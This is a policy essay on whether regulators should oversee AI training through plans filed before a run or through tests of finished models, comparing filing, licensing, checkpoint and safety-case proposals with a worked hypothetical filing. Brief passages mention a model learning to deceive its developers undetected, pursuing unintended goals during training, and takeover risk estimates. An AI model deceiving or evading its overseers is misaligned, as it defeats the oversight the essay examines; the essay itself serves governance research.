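# Should Oversight of AI Training Attach to Declared Plans or to Finished Models?

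## Where oversight can attach in the making of an AI model

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day. These programs can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and only a few companies do it.

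Governments that want to oversee AI models have to choose when their rules apply. Most oversight today applies to finished models, usually shortly before release. A model is finished when its training is complete enough for testers to try it as people would use it. Alternatively, a developer could give a regulator a declared plan, or filing, before training starts, stating what it will train, how, what result it expects and what safeguards it will use. The regulator would later compare the filing with the resulting model. How much either approach can achieve depends on what people know, and can still change, at each step of making a model.

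### The stages of development

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially changes a model. Before the largest run, a developer makes many small ones to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that people often call these "derisking runs". Such preparation is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. At two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that never came out. (These are shares of money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a big run does, so final runs probably make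 up a larger share of the computation itself.)

At the planning stage, the developer can still change the model's size, data and design, or decide not to train it. A regulator could review the results of trial runs. It could also ask for tests of the previous model, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists as a way to learn how dangerous abilities grow with size. Both kinds of evidence come from small or older models rather than the planned one.

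The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers can follow its progress through the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and return to one when a run fails, which happens routinely according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). An inspector could examine the loss, the record of chips in use, or a checkpoint. Stopping a run early saves the remaining computing, but changing the model's basic design means starting over.

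Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next.

Leaving out post-training is a large omission. At this stage, developers turn the pretrained model into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, so much can still change at moderate cost. The model also gains much of its capability at this stage. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure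 of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though almost three years separate them. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer.

That pattern broke in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since then than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the earlier gains, and also the later ones if they had extended the old trend into 2026.

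Developers test throughout development, but outside testers tend to come in when the model is nearly complete. Their main difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. A model with better tools or more time to think will often solve tasks it failed before, so a low score may only mean the test was weak. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but it would have needed more hard tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and ran a small number of its own tests. It based its assessment mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview. Outside assessment of a finished model can therefore rely partly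 on the developer's account of it. At this stage the developer can still add safeguards, do more post-training or hold the model back, but it has already paid for the training run.

The model may also have been in use for some time. Companies use new models internally to write code, produce training data and run experiments, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will operate first inside the firms that build them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, quote Anthropic's description of an earlier Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". They want developers to disclose which tasks such models perform, how long they run without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A regulator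 could inspect all of this if it knew the model existed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the problem as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could force companies to disclose. A company can easily withdraw the model from staff, but it is harder to undo the model's contributions to the company's code or to the next model's training data.

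At release, the developer makes the model available to customers, either through an online service or as files that anyone can download. The developer can shut down the service but cannot recall the files. Developers also keep modifying models after release, since fine-tuning an existing model avoids a new pretraining run, so a model that passed its tests in March may differ from the one on sale in September. Researchers are working on models that keep learning while in use, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that the idea of "the model" as a single object will become outdated.

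### Five points of attachment

A rule can attach to the company, the plan, the run in progress, the finished model or its use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that oversight should attach to the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Such a rule covers failures that no test of a model would catch, such as poor protection of research secrets or careless vetting of staff. It also suits continuing access for outside evaluators, such as Anthropic's plan, announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to embed evaluators who would see roughly what its internal risk teams see. However, a regulator cannot tell from a spending figure which of a company's training runs deserve attention.

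A rule about plans needs a trigger that officials can check before any model exists. The usual choice is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to any model whose training uses more than a set number of operations (FLOP). The total is the number of operations one chip performs in a week, multiplied by the number of chips and the number of weeks. In a worked example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Heim and Koessler recommend the threshold only as a first filter, because computation is a crude proxy for risk.

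Training compute has since become a cruder measure. Heim and Koessler left fine-tuning out of the count, partly because it usually came to around 1% of pretraining computation. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of the total. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models would not have triggered a filing under the 2023 US executive order, which set its threshold at that level.

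A required filing may include a capability forecast and a safety case. A capability forecast is a prediction of what a model will be able to do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Before training, that activity might be the training run, and the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the model.

For a run in progress, a regulator could require tests at agreed checkpoints. The UK government suggested such tests in 2023, partly to "identify inaccuracies in pretraining predictions", and the results could lead a developer to pause or adjust the run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing by type of work and disclose the totals. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, and may not even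 be settled until training ends. This seems a serious objection to rules about abilities but a much weaker one to rules about logs, because the computation a run has used so far is always a definite amount.

The main appeal of rules about the finished model is that they can refer to what testers observe. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a developer becomes subject to such a rule by discovering a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one.

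Rules about use fall largely on the organization that uses a model, such as a bank or hospital. They suit harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair loan decisions, but are poorly suited to deception by the model, because its users have little ability to detect a tendency it acquired in training.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts thresholds differently, by whether they are based on the developer, the cost, the model or its impact. A regulator can know a developer's size, and roughly the cost, before a run begins, but can learn benchmark scores and numbers of users only later.

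### The short case for each side

In an essay on the limits of testing before release, METR argues for acting early. Before a model is released, thieves can steal its weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), employees can secretly misuse it, and it can pursue goals its developer did not intend, during training or internal use. A test just before release may therefore come too late. Training is also harder to reverse than deployment, because a company can switch off a service, but thieves can still steal the weights after training stops. METR therefore wants developers to forecast the abilities of future models and avoid building ones they cannot safely handle. Declared plans reach the regulator while the developer can still choose not to build the model.

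A plan describes a model that does not exist yet. If its forecast is wrong, the safety case may describe a model quite unlike the one that training produces. Testers can probe a finished model, repeat one another's work and discover abilities that nobody thought to forecast. METR grants that testing before release is likely necessary, though insufficient alone. But oversight that relies on the finished model comes late, after the developer has spent the money and when its staff may already depend on the model.

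Much of this disagreement seems to depend on how well developers can predict what a training run will produce. If they predict well, a regulator can act early on good information. Otherwise, filings mostly record guesses, although a wrong guess may still be useful once there is a result to compare it with.

### An invented filing

Suppose that a developer files these three statements a month before a run:

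1. Pretraining will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
2. The finished model will solve 55% of a fixed set of 200 software tasks, with an 80% chance that the score falls between 45% and 65%.
3. If any version of the model solves more than 70% of the tasks, training will stop, and no employee will use the model until the regulator has replied.

An official can check the first statement with a calculator. Denain and Wu's estimates use chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the top of their range for pretraining is 35% of that peak. At that rate, a hundred thousand chips perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and need 100 days for the declared run, which costs about $480 million at $2 per chip per hour. If the company that rents out the chips recorded 200 days at the same rate, the declaration was wrong.

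The run begins. On day 50 the loss matches the forecast from the trial runs, and it still does when pretraining ends on day 100. Post-training takes eight more weeks, during which the score on the developer's own tests rises to 58%. Employees start using the model on day 140, and an outside team gets access on day 170.

Forecast error is the difference between a capability forecast and the measured result. In the developer's own test, it is 3 percentage points. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a score near 55% is about 3.5 points (the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 / 200), so a gap this size could arise by chance even if the forecast were exactly right. The outside team then puts more work into elicitation, giving the model better tools, more thinking time and a second attempt at each task it fails. The model now solves 71%, which raises the error to 16 points. This result is outside the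 declared range and above the stopping line, and employees have already been using the model for a month.

The developer never wrote down the test conditions, so it can report a score within the forecast range while the outside team reports one far outside it for the same model, and neither score is false. The miss doesn't prove bad faith, since a forecaster who gives honest 80% ranges should expect one result in five to fall outside them. The loss was as expected, which suggests that the surprise came from post-training or from the difference between the two tests. The official can ask for the saved versions from the last eight weeks and have the outside team run its test on each one to find the day the model crossed 70%.

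## Proposals for notice and approval before training

In the invented filing, the developer decided for itself what to declare. Several researchers and campaigners have proposed rules that would decide this in advance, but they differ on what a developer must file, who reads it, and whether training has to wait for an answer.

### Notice without permission

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" where appropriate, and to give governments the details they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggested eight things a company could tell the public or its government before a run starts:

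1. when training will begin and end;
2. how many operations it will use;
3. what the pretraining data contain, such as biological sequences, and how the company keeps outsiders from tampering with them;
4. how capable it expects the model to be, what risks follow, and whether the model will come near a risk threshold;
5. how it will monitor progress and risks during training;
6. where the chips are, who owns them, what powers them and how much computing each site has;
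7. how it protects its buildings, staff and computers;
8. who will test the model, with what resources, and for how many weeks or months.

Governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's own announcement. Belfield argues that if they knew the dates in advance, public testing institutes could keep staff free, and police and cybersecurity agencies could prepare. Anyone with the filing can also easily check later whether the testers got the time the company promised them.

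Expected capability is much harder to verify. Belfield would check it against the declared computation, the amount of data and the length of the run. Scaling laws, the regular relations between the size of a run and the resulting performance, imply that all four figures should be in proportion. If they are, the regulator can be more confident in each; otherwise, it has a reason to ask questions.

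The developer in the invented filing, for example, declares 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A common approximation puts the computation for pretraining at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it reads). Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computation. Together these imply a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens of data. If the developer declared only 3 trillion tokens, it might plan to reuse the same text many times or to spend most of the computation on reinforcement learning, or it might have left some data out. The official can't tell which from the numbers, but can ask the developer about each possibility.

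All four figures in this check come from the same company, so they can agree with one another and still be wrong, a limit Belfield does not discuss. It would help to get at least one from another source, such as the firm that rents out the chips. Scaling laws for pretraining are also of little use for predicting what post-training will add. Belfield does accept that "surprises can happen", and wants companies to explain how they will watch for them.

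One of the three objections Belfield answers is that filing would burden companies. Belfield replies that a frontier run already involves long planning, so the company has the information, and the paperwork would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. This is convincing for dates, chips and sites, but less so for expected capability, where Belfield argues that companies *should* have predictions if they are keeping their other commitments.

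The second objection is that competitors could learn commercial secrets, using the dates and the amount of computation to work out a company's costs and its next release date. Belfield would give sensitive details to governments only, and argues that sharing with a government, or with everyone, should not raise the competition-law problems that private exchanges between rivals raise. But for most of the sensitive items, Belfield says only that somebody must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, so it is unclear how much the public would see.

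A company could state publicly that its security is good enough and give the details only to the government, such as which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it meets. Publishing a data centre's location might attract attackers, but the largest sites are already hard to hide because satellite images can show gas turbines and connections to power plants.

### From notice to permission

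A company that shared all eight items could still begin training whenever it liked. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield had already described notice as a first step. Companies would begin by telling the government about planned runs above 10²⁶ operations. As models became more capable, regulators could also ask for a risk assessment, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. This assessment might be a safety case for the run. Independent assessors would comment on the company's assessment, or auditors would carry out their own.

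In the last step, regulators would approve individual training runs, as they already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless regulators were satisfied that the risks were low enough.

Belfield expects some companies to be tempted to train in secret, so the plan includes checks on data centres. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run, and the check would not reveal what it was computing. Governments could also allow only compliant companies to buy large numbers of advanced chips. A separate decision before release would use independent tests of the finished model, so Belfield's proposal covers both declared plans and finished models.

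Belfield openly states that the proposals depend on the assumption that more computation will continue to drive most progress. If better algorithms drove it instead, the proposals would be "much less motivating". Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a developer could train a strong model below the threshold without having to give notice. Belfield also expected the threshold to rise over time to keep the number of regulated models small, which would exempt even more strong models.

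### An approval process borrowed from aviation

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out the approval step in far more detail, modeling it on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. An imagined Federal AI Administration would have to give permission before training and again before deployment.

The developer begins with informal talks and reports how much computation it plans to use for pretraining and fine-tuning combined. Any model above 10²⁶ operations enters the process. The agency may also include a model slightly below that threshold or one with an unusual design.

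Next, the agency sets up a Board of independent machine-learning experts, senior officials and any consultants the Board asks for. The Board decides how closely to supervise the project. It considers how experienced the developer is, whether the design has novel features, and how soon the developer wants to release the model.

The developer then submits a Training Authorization Application with five parts:

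- **Model details:** the full design, the training data and the planned use.
- **Timeline:** the number of operations, with a schedule covering pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- **Capability estimates:** predicted test scores at several checkpoints, each with a tolerance range and supporting evidence.
- **Safety measures:** precautions already in place when training starts, with enough margin for a model somewhat more capable than expected.
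- **Site security:** data centres that can withstand the kind of thief such a model would attract.

The Board can inspect whatever it needs to verify these claims, and it concentrates on the capability estimates. If it can't confirm that the reasoning behind them is sound, it will probably refuse approval. The developer may start training only after receiving approval, which fixes the design, timeline, computing budget and sites.

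During the run, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint and compares the scores with its estimates. If a score falls outside the tolerance range, the developer must revise its later estimates. If the revised estimates indicate a much more capable model, the developer must also strengthen security. The Board can pause the run, and Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly. The Board can also pause the run if it would probably have refused an application containing the revised estimates.

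Salvador argues that this gives developers a reason to forecast accurately, because predicting too much means paying for security they don't need and predicting too little risks a pause. The incentive is real, but the two outcomes may not be equally bad. A developer that fears a pause more than the expense of extra guards has reason to file an estimate above its best guess. It could also ask for a wide tolerance range, which Salvador would sometimes allow for novel models.

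The right response to a surprise is also less clear than the procedure makes it seem. Salvador accepts that the developer may be unable to explain the surprise, since a developer that understood the cause would probably have predicted the result. The developer could regain the Board's confidence by getting its next predictions right, or by arguing that the new abilities are not dangerous. But a run lasting a few months may have few checkpoints left at which to do this.

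Salvador also acknowledges that developers could falsify results or use a model internally without permission, and that the threshold may become outdated. By late 2023, Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Salvador suggests that a first version of the scheme might require approval only before sale, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. Until then, the scheme would not cover training plans.

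### Licences and bans

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes requiring a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. Applicants would present detailed plans for reducing risk, in line with the Seoul commitments, including procedures for shutting down a system if its risks prove unacceptable.

ControlAI also proposes two supporting licences. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if their changes did not significantly increase its capability. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. About a hundred of the chips in Denain and Wu's cost estimates are enough to reach that level, and at full speed they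 would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. ControlAI would therefore regulate many data centres that could not practically train a model above the 10²⁵ threshold, perhaps because a developer could otherwise divide a run among several of them.

ControlAI would ban some systems whatever the plan: AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment, AI that improves other AI, and AI without a safety case. The ban on AI that improves other AI would directly affect the companies' current use of models in research, and in that respect ControlAI's proposal is much stricter than Salvador's. The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue offenders criminally, while a Safety Board could order a shutdown. The licence conditions cover precautions, not a forecast of capabilities, so there may be no prediction to compare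 with the result when training ends.

Avin's flowchart for national regulation, in *AI Regulation*, uses a planned model's expected capability to decide whether its developer needs permission to train it. Companies that supply computing would turn away developers on a sanctions list. Other developers would classify a planned model by risk before training it. A low-risk model would fall under other laws instead, while training a very high-risk one would be a serious crime. To train a high-risk model, the developer would need either a licence from a national regulator or permission through a recognised peer-review process. The developer would then assess the risks, have an auditor review the assessment and report it to the regulator.

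Up to this point Avin's proposal is another licence, but it would then require the developer to train the smallest version of the model that works. Outside evaluators test this version, and the developer logs it with the regulator. If it behaves in unexpected and risky ways, development stops and the developer publishes a warning to other researchers. Otherwise the developer trains larger versions step by step, sending each checkpoint for evaluation. The initial sorting still depends on a guess about capability, but evaluators can test a real model before the developer has spent most of the money.

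The blueprint's weak point is that a danger can first appear between two model sizes. Avin's list of threats that the blueprint does not yet address includes a model that learns to deceive its developers without showing any sign of it at the previous step.

### Objections to approving plans

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that the approval regulation used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) transfers easily to AI. Carpenter, a political scientist, wrote a history of the agency. Approval regulation of this kind requires a firm to run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results.

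The first difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is defining the product. A pill on sale has the same composition as the pill in the trial, whereas developers alter a model, connect it to tools and build it into other systems. The second is deep uncertainty about harm. Regulators can ask whether a drug damages the liver because they know that drugs sometimes do, but for frontier AI they may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that harm may spread beyond a model's users, and that many parties share the work of building and adapting it. They don't rule out approval, but they think regulators should learn from other kinds of AI rules first, and that better tests would remove some of the obstacles.

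Approval before training seems to make the first two problems worse, because nobody can experiment on a model that does not exist. Permission to begin a clinical trial is perhaps a closer comparison than permission to sell a drug. Salvador, citing Carpenter and Ezell, agrees that a complete list of safety requirements will be hard to write. The scheme partly avoids this difficulty by having the Board and the developer settle the deployment requirements during training, when they have some results to look at. This helps with the decision to deploy, but the decision to train still depends on estimates.

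Another objection is that a single run is the wrong thing to regulate. Partly for this reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) propose selecting companies for regulation by how much they spend on research. A company could file an accurate plan for every model and still be careless about protecting research secrets or vetting staff. A spending rule would also still cover a company whose algorithms became so efficient that none of its runs reached the compute threshold.

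This is a strong argument against using computation alone to decide who is regulated, but not really an argument against filings, because Ball and Ramakrishnan say their structure is compatible with a range of duties, "from less to more stringent". A legislature could select companies by spending and then require each to file a plan before every large run. Someone would still have to define "large", but a mistake in the definition would matter less, since the regulator would already have a relationship with the company.

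Model registries are less demanding. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register that would record details such as a model's design, its size, and the computation and data used to train it. Other businesses would be allowed to use only registered models, which gives developers a commercial reason to comply. One advantage is that the entries describe something that exists. But if developers have to register a model only before release, the government learns about it too late to affect the training run, and a model kept for internal use may never be registered.

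### Evaluators inside the company

By late 2026, some of the most prominent proposals relied more on people with access to the company than on documents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive named five elements for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improving AI, and control over the industry's pace of progress.

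The first element would impose the most extensive duty at the start of training. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would give sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators. The government could block a model's release, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Under this outline, the government could stop training, but companies would have no stated duty to wait for approval.

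Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would examine a company's safety practices and risk controls. They could notice a change of plan that no one had reported to the regulator. Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and says it moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps are voluntary, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules. Amodei agrees that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

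In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Amodei saying that the new rules should leave existing liability intact and that states should mostly be free to go further. Mowshowitz supports both points, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Under the first point, a company that caused harm could not use compliance as a defence, so a regulator's acceptance of its declared plan would not protect it from a lawsuit.

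In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four options they describe as tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another is to set minimum shares of a company's computing, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else, including training. Auditors inside the company would check the shares. They would not have to judge whether each experiment was really about safety, because the company would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. If it used the safety share to make its models stronger, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the benefit.

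Their third option would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That is nearly twenty times as long as Anthropic's waiting period. Neither this rule nor the computing shares would require anyone to predict what a model will be able to do, although the government would measure capabilities to see whether the limits were working.

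The last option, a limit on risk, comes closest to a declared plan. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would require that danger to stay below a maximum. Lifland and colleagues argue that the assessment has to look forward, because testing afterwards is useless if a single failure is irreversible. Companies might need written plans for what to do if, for example, a training run produces a more capable model than expected.

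Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of roughly 1% existential risk per company per month. If three companies each ran this risk for a year and a half, the combined risk would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). This is close to the 40% chance of an irreversible AI takeover that they use to illustrate what the United States could achieve alone, compared with 75% at full speed. They call the limit "enormously high" and contrast it with the FAA's bound of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much would depend on the assessors' judgement. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing are cruder but harder to abuse, because the same percentages apply to everyone.

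In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht complains that no one knows what "pacing" means or how it would work, so supporters and opponents argue about different policies. The complaint has some force, because the proposals differ. Amodei wants evaluators and a waiting period, while Lifland and colleagues want to reallocate computing. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's Pachocki would have each company stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss until its ability to monitor models catches up. Leicht concludes that people should work out the mechanisms now, because governments will probably try to slow AI down at some point and may otherwise choose a bad mechanism.

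### The proposals compared

Embedded evaluators would see more than any filing contains, and they would see it sooner. But unless someone also makes the company write its expectations down before the run, there is no fixed prediction to hold it to. Salvador is the only one who clearly requires a comparison between forecast capabilities and measured ones. (The governance researcher Alan Chan has separately suggested testing how well developers predict their models' behaviour.)

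| Proposal | Trigger | What the company provides | Power to stop training | Later comparison of filing and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, sharing information | A frontier training run | Eight items, some for the government only | None | Suggested, not required |
| Belfield, phased path | 10²⁶ operations, rising over time | Notice, later a risk assessment | Refusal, in the last step | Audits of chip use; none specified for capabilities |
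| Salvador | 10²⁶ operations | Five-part application with capability estimates | Refusal or a pause | Required at each checkpoint |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ operations | Plans for reducing risk and shutting down | Refusal, loss of licence, shutdown | None specified |
| Avin | High risk, judged by expected capabilities | Risk assessment, then checkpoints | Refusal; a halt after unexpected risks | Partial: evaluators look for unexpected behaviour |
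| Ball and Ramakrishnan | $1 billion a year in research spending | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Model registries | Release of a model | Description of the finished model | None | No forecast to compare |
| Amodei | Start of training or internal use | Risk assessment; access for evaluators | Government may block | None specified |
| Lifland and colleagues | Work at a frontier company | Computing records or access for risk assessors | A pause, computing shares or a risk limit | Auditors check computing against the required shares |

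## Safety cases written before training

Belfield suggested that regulators might in time ask for a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe, as well as notice of the run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In the paper's sketch, the scope is a model pretrained with 10²⁶ operations that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The arguments have to explain why the evidence shows that the model meets that objective, and reviewers assume the model is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

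Some of the evidence in the sketch, such as capability test results and a report from outside testers, requires a finished model. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case could also inform the decision to begin training, but at that point there is no model to test.

### What a developer can claim in advance

Before training, a developer can claim that the model will lack a dangerous ability, that the training run will be secure and closely monitored, or that training will stop if the model scores above a set threshold on a specified test.

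The claim about ability rests on a forecast. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists seven assumptions behind such forecasts. The developer must have thought of every way the next model could cause harm. Its tests must draw out the model's best performance and measure precursors well, meaning the lesser abilities expected to appear before a dangerous one. Models must show these precursors before they become dangerous, with a wide enough gap for testers to react. The developer must also track everything that makes models stronger, and turn all this into an accurate forecast.

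Barnett and Thiergart think developers could track the precursors, but they see no rigorous way at present to show that the precursors always come first or that the gap is wide enough. They argue that regulators should halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. Today, that would probably rule out any training run whose safety depended on a forecast alone.

Claims about security and monitoring are easier to check because they describe how the company operates, including who can copy the model and how quickly staff would notice if it did something it shouldn't. But the security needed depends partly on how capable the model turns out to be.

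A stopping claim commits the developer to an action. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leading developers, includes a "pre-scaleup safety case" that a developer would write before training its leading model further. The developer would use test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the current model's behaviour to argue that the next increase in scale will not produce a hazardous ability without the necessary safeguards. A third party would have to approve the case, and the developer would halt at the scale the case allows. METR warns that these measures may be inadequate for the most advanced developers.

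| Claim | On filing day | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will lack a dangerous ability | Reviewers can check only the reasoning and the data from older models | Testers can check each saved version, but later training may change the answer | Testers can check the finished model, as far as elicitation allows |
| The run is secure and watched | Inspectors can check that the precautions exist | Inspectors can check that they work | Logs may reveal a theft, but a skilled thief may leave no trace |
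| Training will stop at a named test result | Reviewers can check that the test is precise and that someone has the power to stop the run | Testers can see whether the score passes the level, and chip records show whether training stopped | Testers can repeat the test on saved versions |

### A safety case for the invented run

Suppose the developer in the invented filing also writes a safety case. It keeps its forecast of 55%, with an 80% range of 45 to 65%, but now specifies the test conditions. An outside team will run the 200 software tasks every week during post-training, using its own tools and allowing two attempts per task.

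- Main claim: the run will not lead to a serious cyberattack, whether by the model or by someone who steals it.
  - Claim A: the model will be unable to break into a well-defended company network without human help.
    - Argument: no earlier model has done so while solving fewer than 70% of the software tasks, and this one should solve 45 to 65%.
    - Evidence: earlier models' scores on both kinds of test, and results from the trial runs.
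  - Claim B: thieves will not be able to copy the model.
    - Argument: the precautions can keep out criminal groups, and a model of the forecast strength would not attract a more capable thief.
    - Evidence: a security firm's failed attempt to break in.
  - Claim C: training will stop within a day if the model solves more than 70% of the tasks.
    - Argument: the outside team sends each score to the data centre, which will cut off the chips.
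    - Evidence: the contract with the data centre, and a rehearsal with an older model.

If everything else stayed the same but the model solved 68% of the tasks halfway through post-training, its score would already be above the range forecast for the finished model.

The argument for claim A fails. The claim may still be true, since the score is below 70%, but four weeks of training remain and the developer no longer has a credible forecast of the final score. Claim B is also weaker. The failed break-in still counts as evidence, but the argument that no stronger thief would want the model relied on the same forecast.

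Claim C still holds, and it allows training to continue because the score is under the limit, though only narrowly. With 200 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 72% would score 68% or less about 12% of the time.

The developer must now replace the failed arguments before it can rely on the case again. It can test directly whether the current version can break into a network. If the version fails despite serious elicitation, that is better evidence for claim A than any forecast, but only for that version. The developer must also revise its forecast, test more often, and either strengthen security or show that the existing precautions are enough for a more capable model. If a later score passes 70%, training stops, but the developer still has the model on its disks. The security therefore has to be adequate for a model that reaches the stopping level, even though the developer expected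 a weaker one.

### Permission to build and permission to operate

The idea of approving a system in stages comes largely from nuclear power. In the United States, a company files a preliminary safety analysis report before building a reactor and a final one before operating it. Under the federal rule on construction permits (reproduced by FindLaw), the regulator may allow building to start before the design is complete. The applicant must describe the main design criteria and a research programme to resolve any open safety questions. The regulator must have reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest completion date in the application, and that the plant can operate at the site without undue risk.

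The permit allows construction, but it does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant requests and receives that approval. Before the plant can operate, the regulator must review the final report and make a new finding about the final design. A newer US rule, eCFR's *§ 53.1309 Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information*, similarly allows unproven features if the applicant has a plan to prove them through analysis or tests.

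In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a regulator could permit construction of a nuclear reactor and leave its definitive safety finding until the operating licence. Three labour unions had challenged a company's permit to build a new type of reactor about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit, which the regulator had granted although its advisory committee was noncommittal about the reactor's safety. The Court ruled as it did partly because the technology was changing fast and engineers might solve problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and the regulator could not take the company's spending into account when deciding on the licence. Even with a licence, the reactor would reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

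Justice Douglas, dissenting, doubted this would work in practice. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The same worry applies to a developer that has paid for most of a training run.

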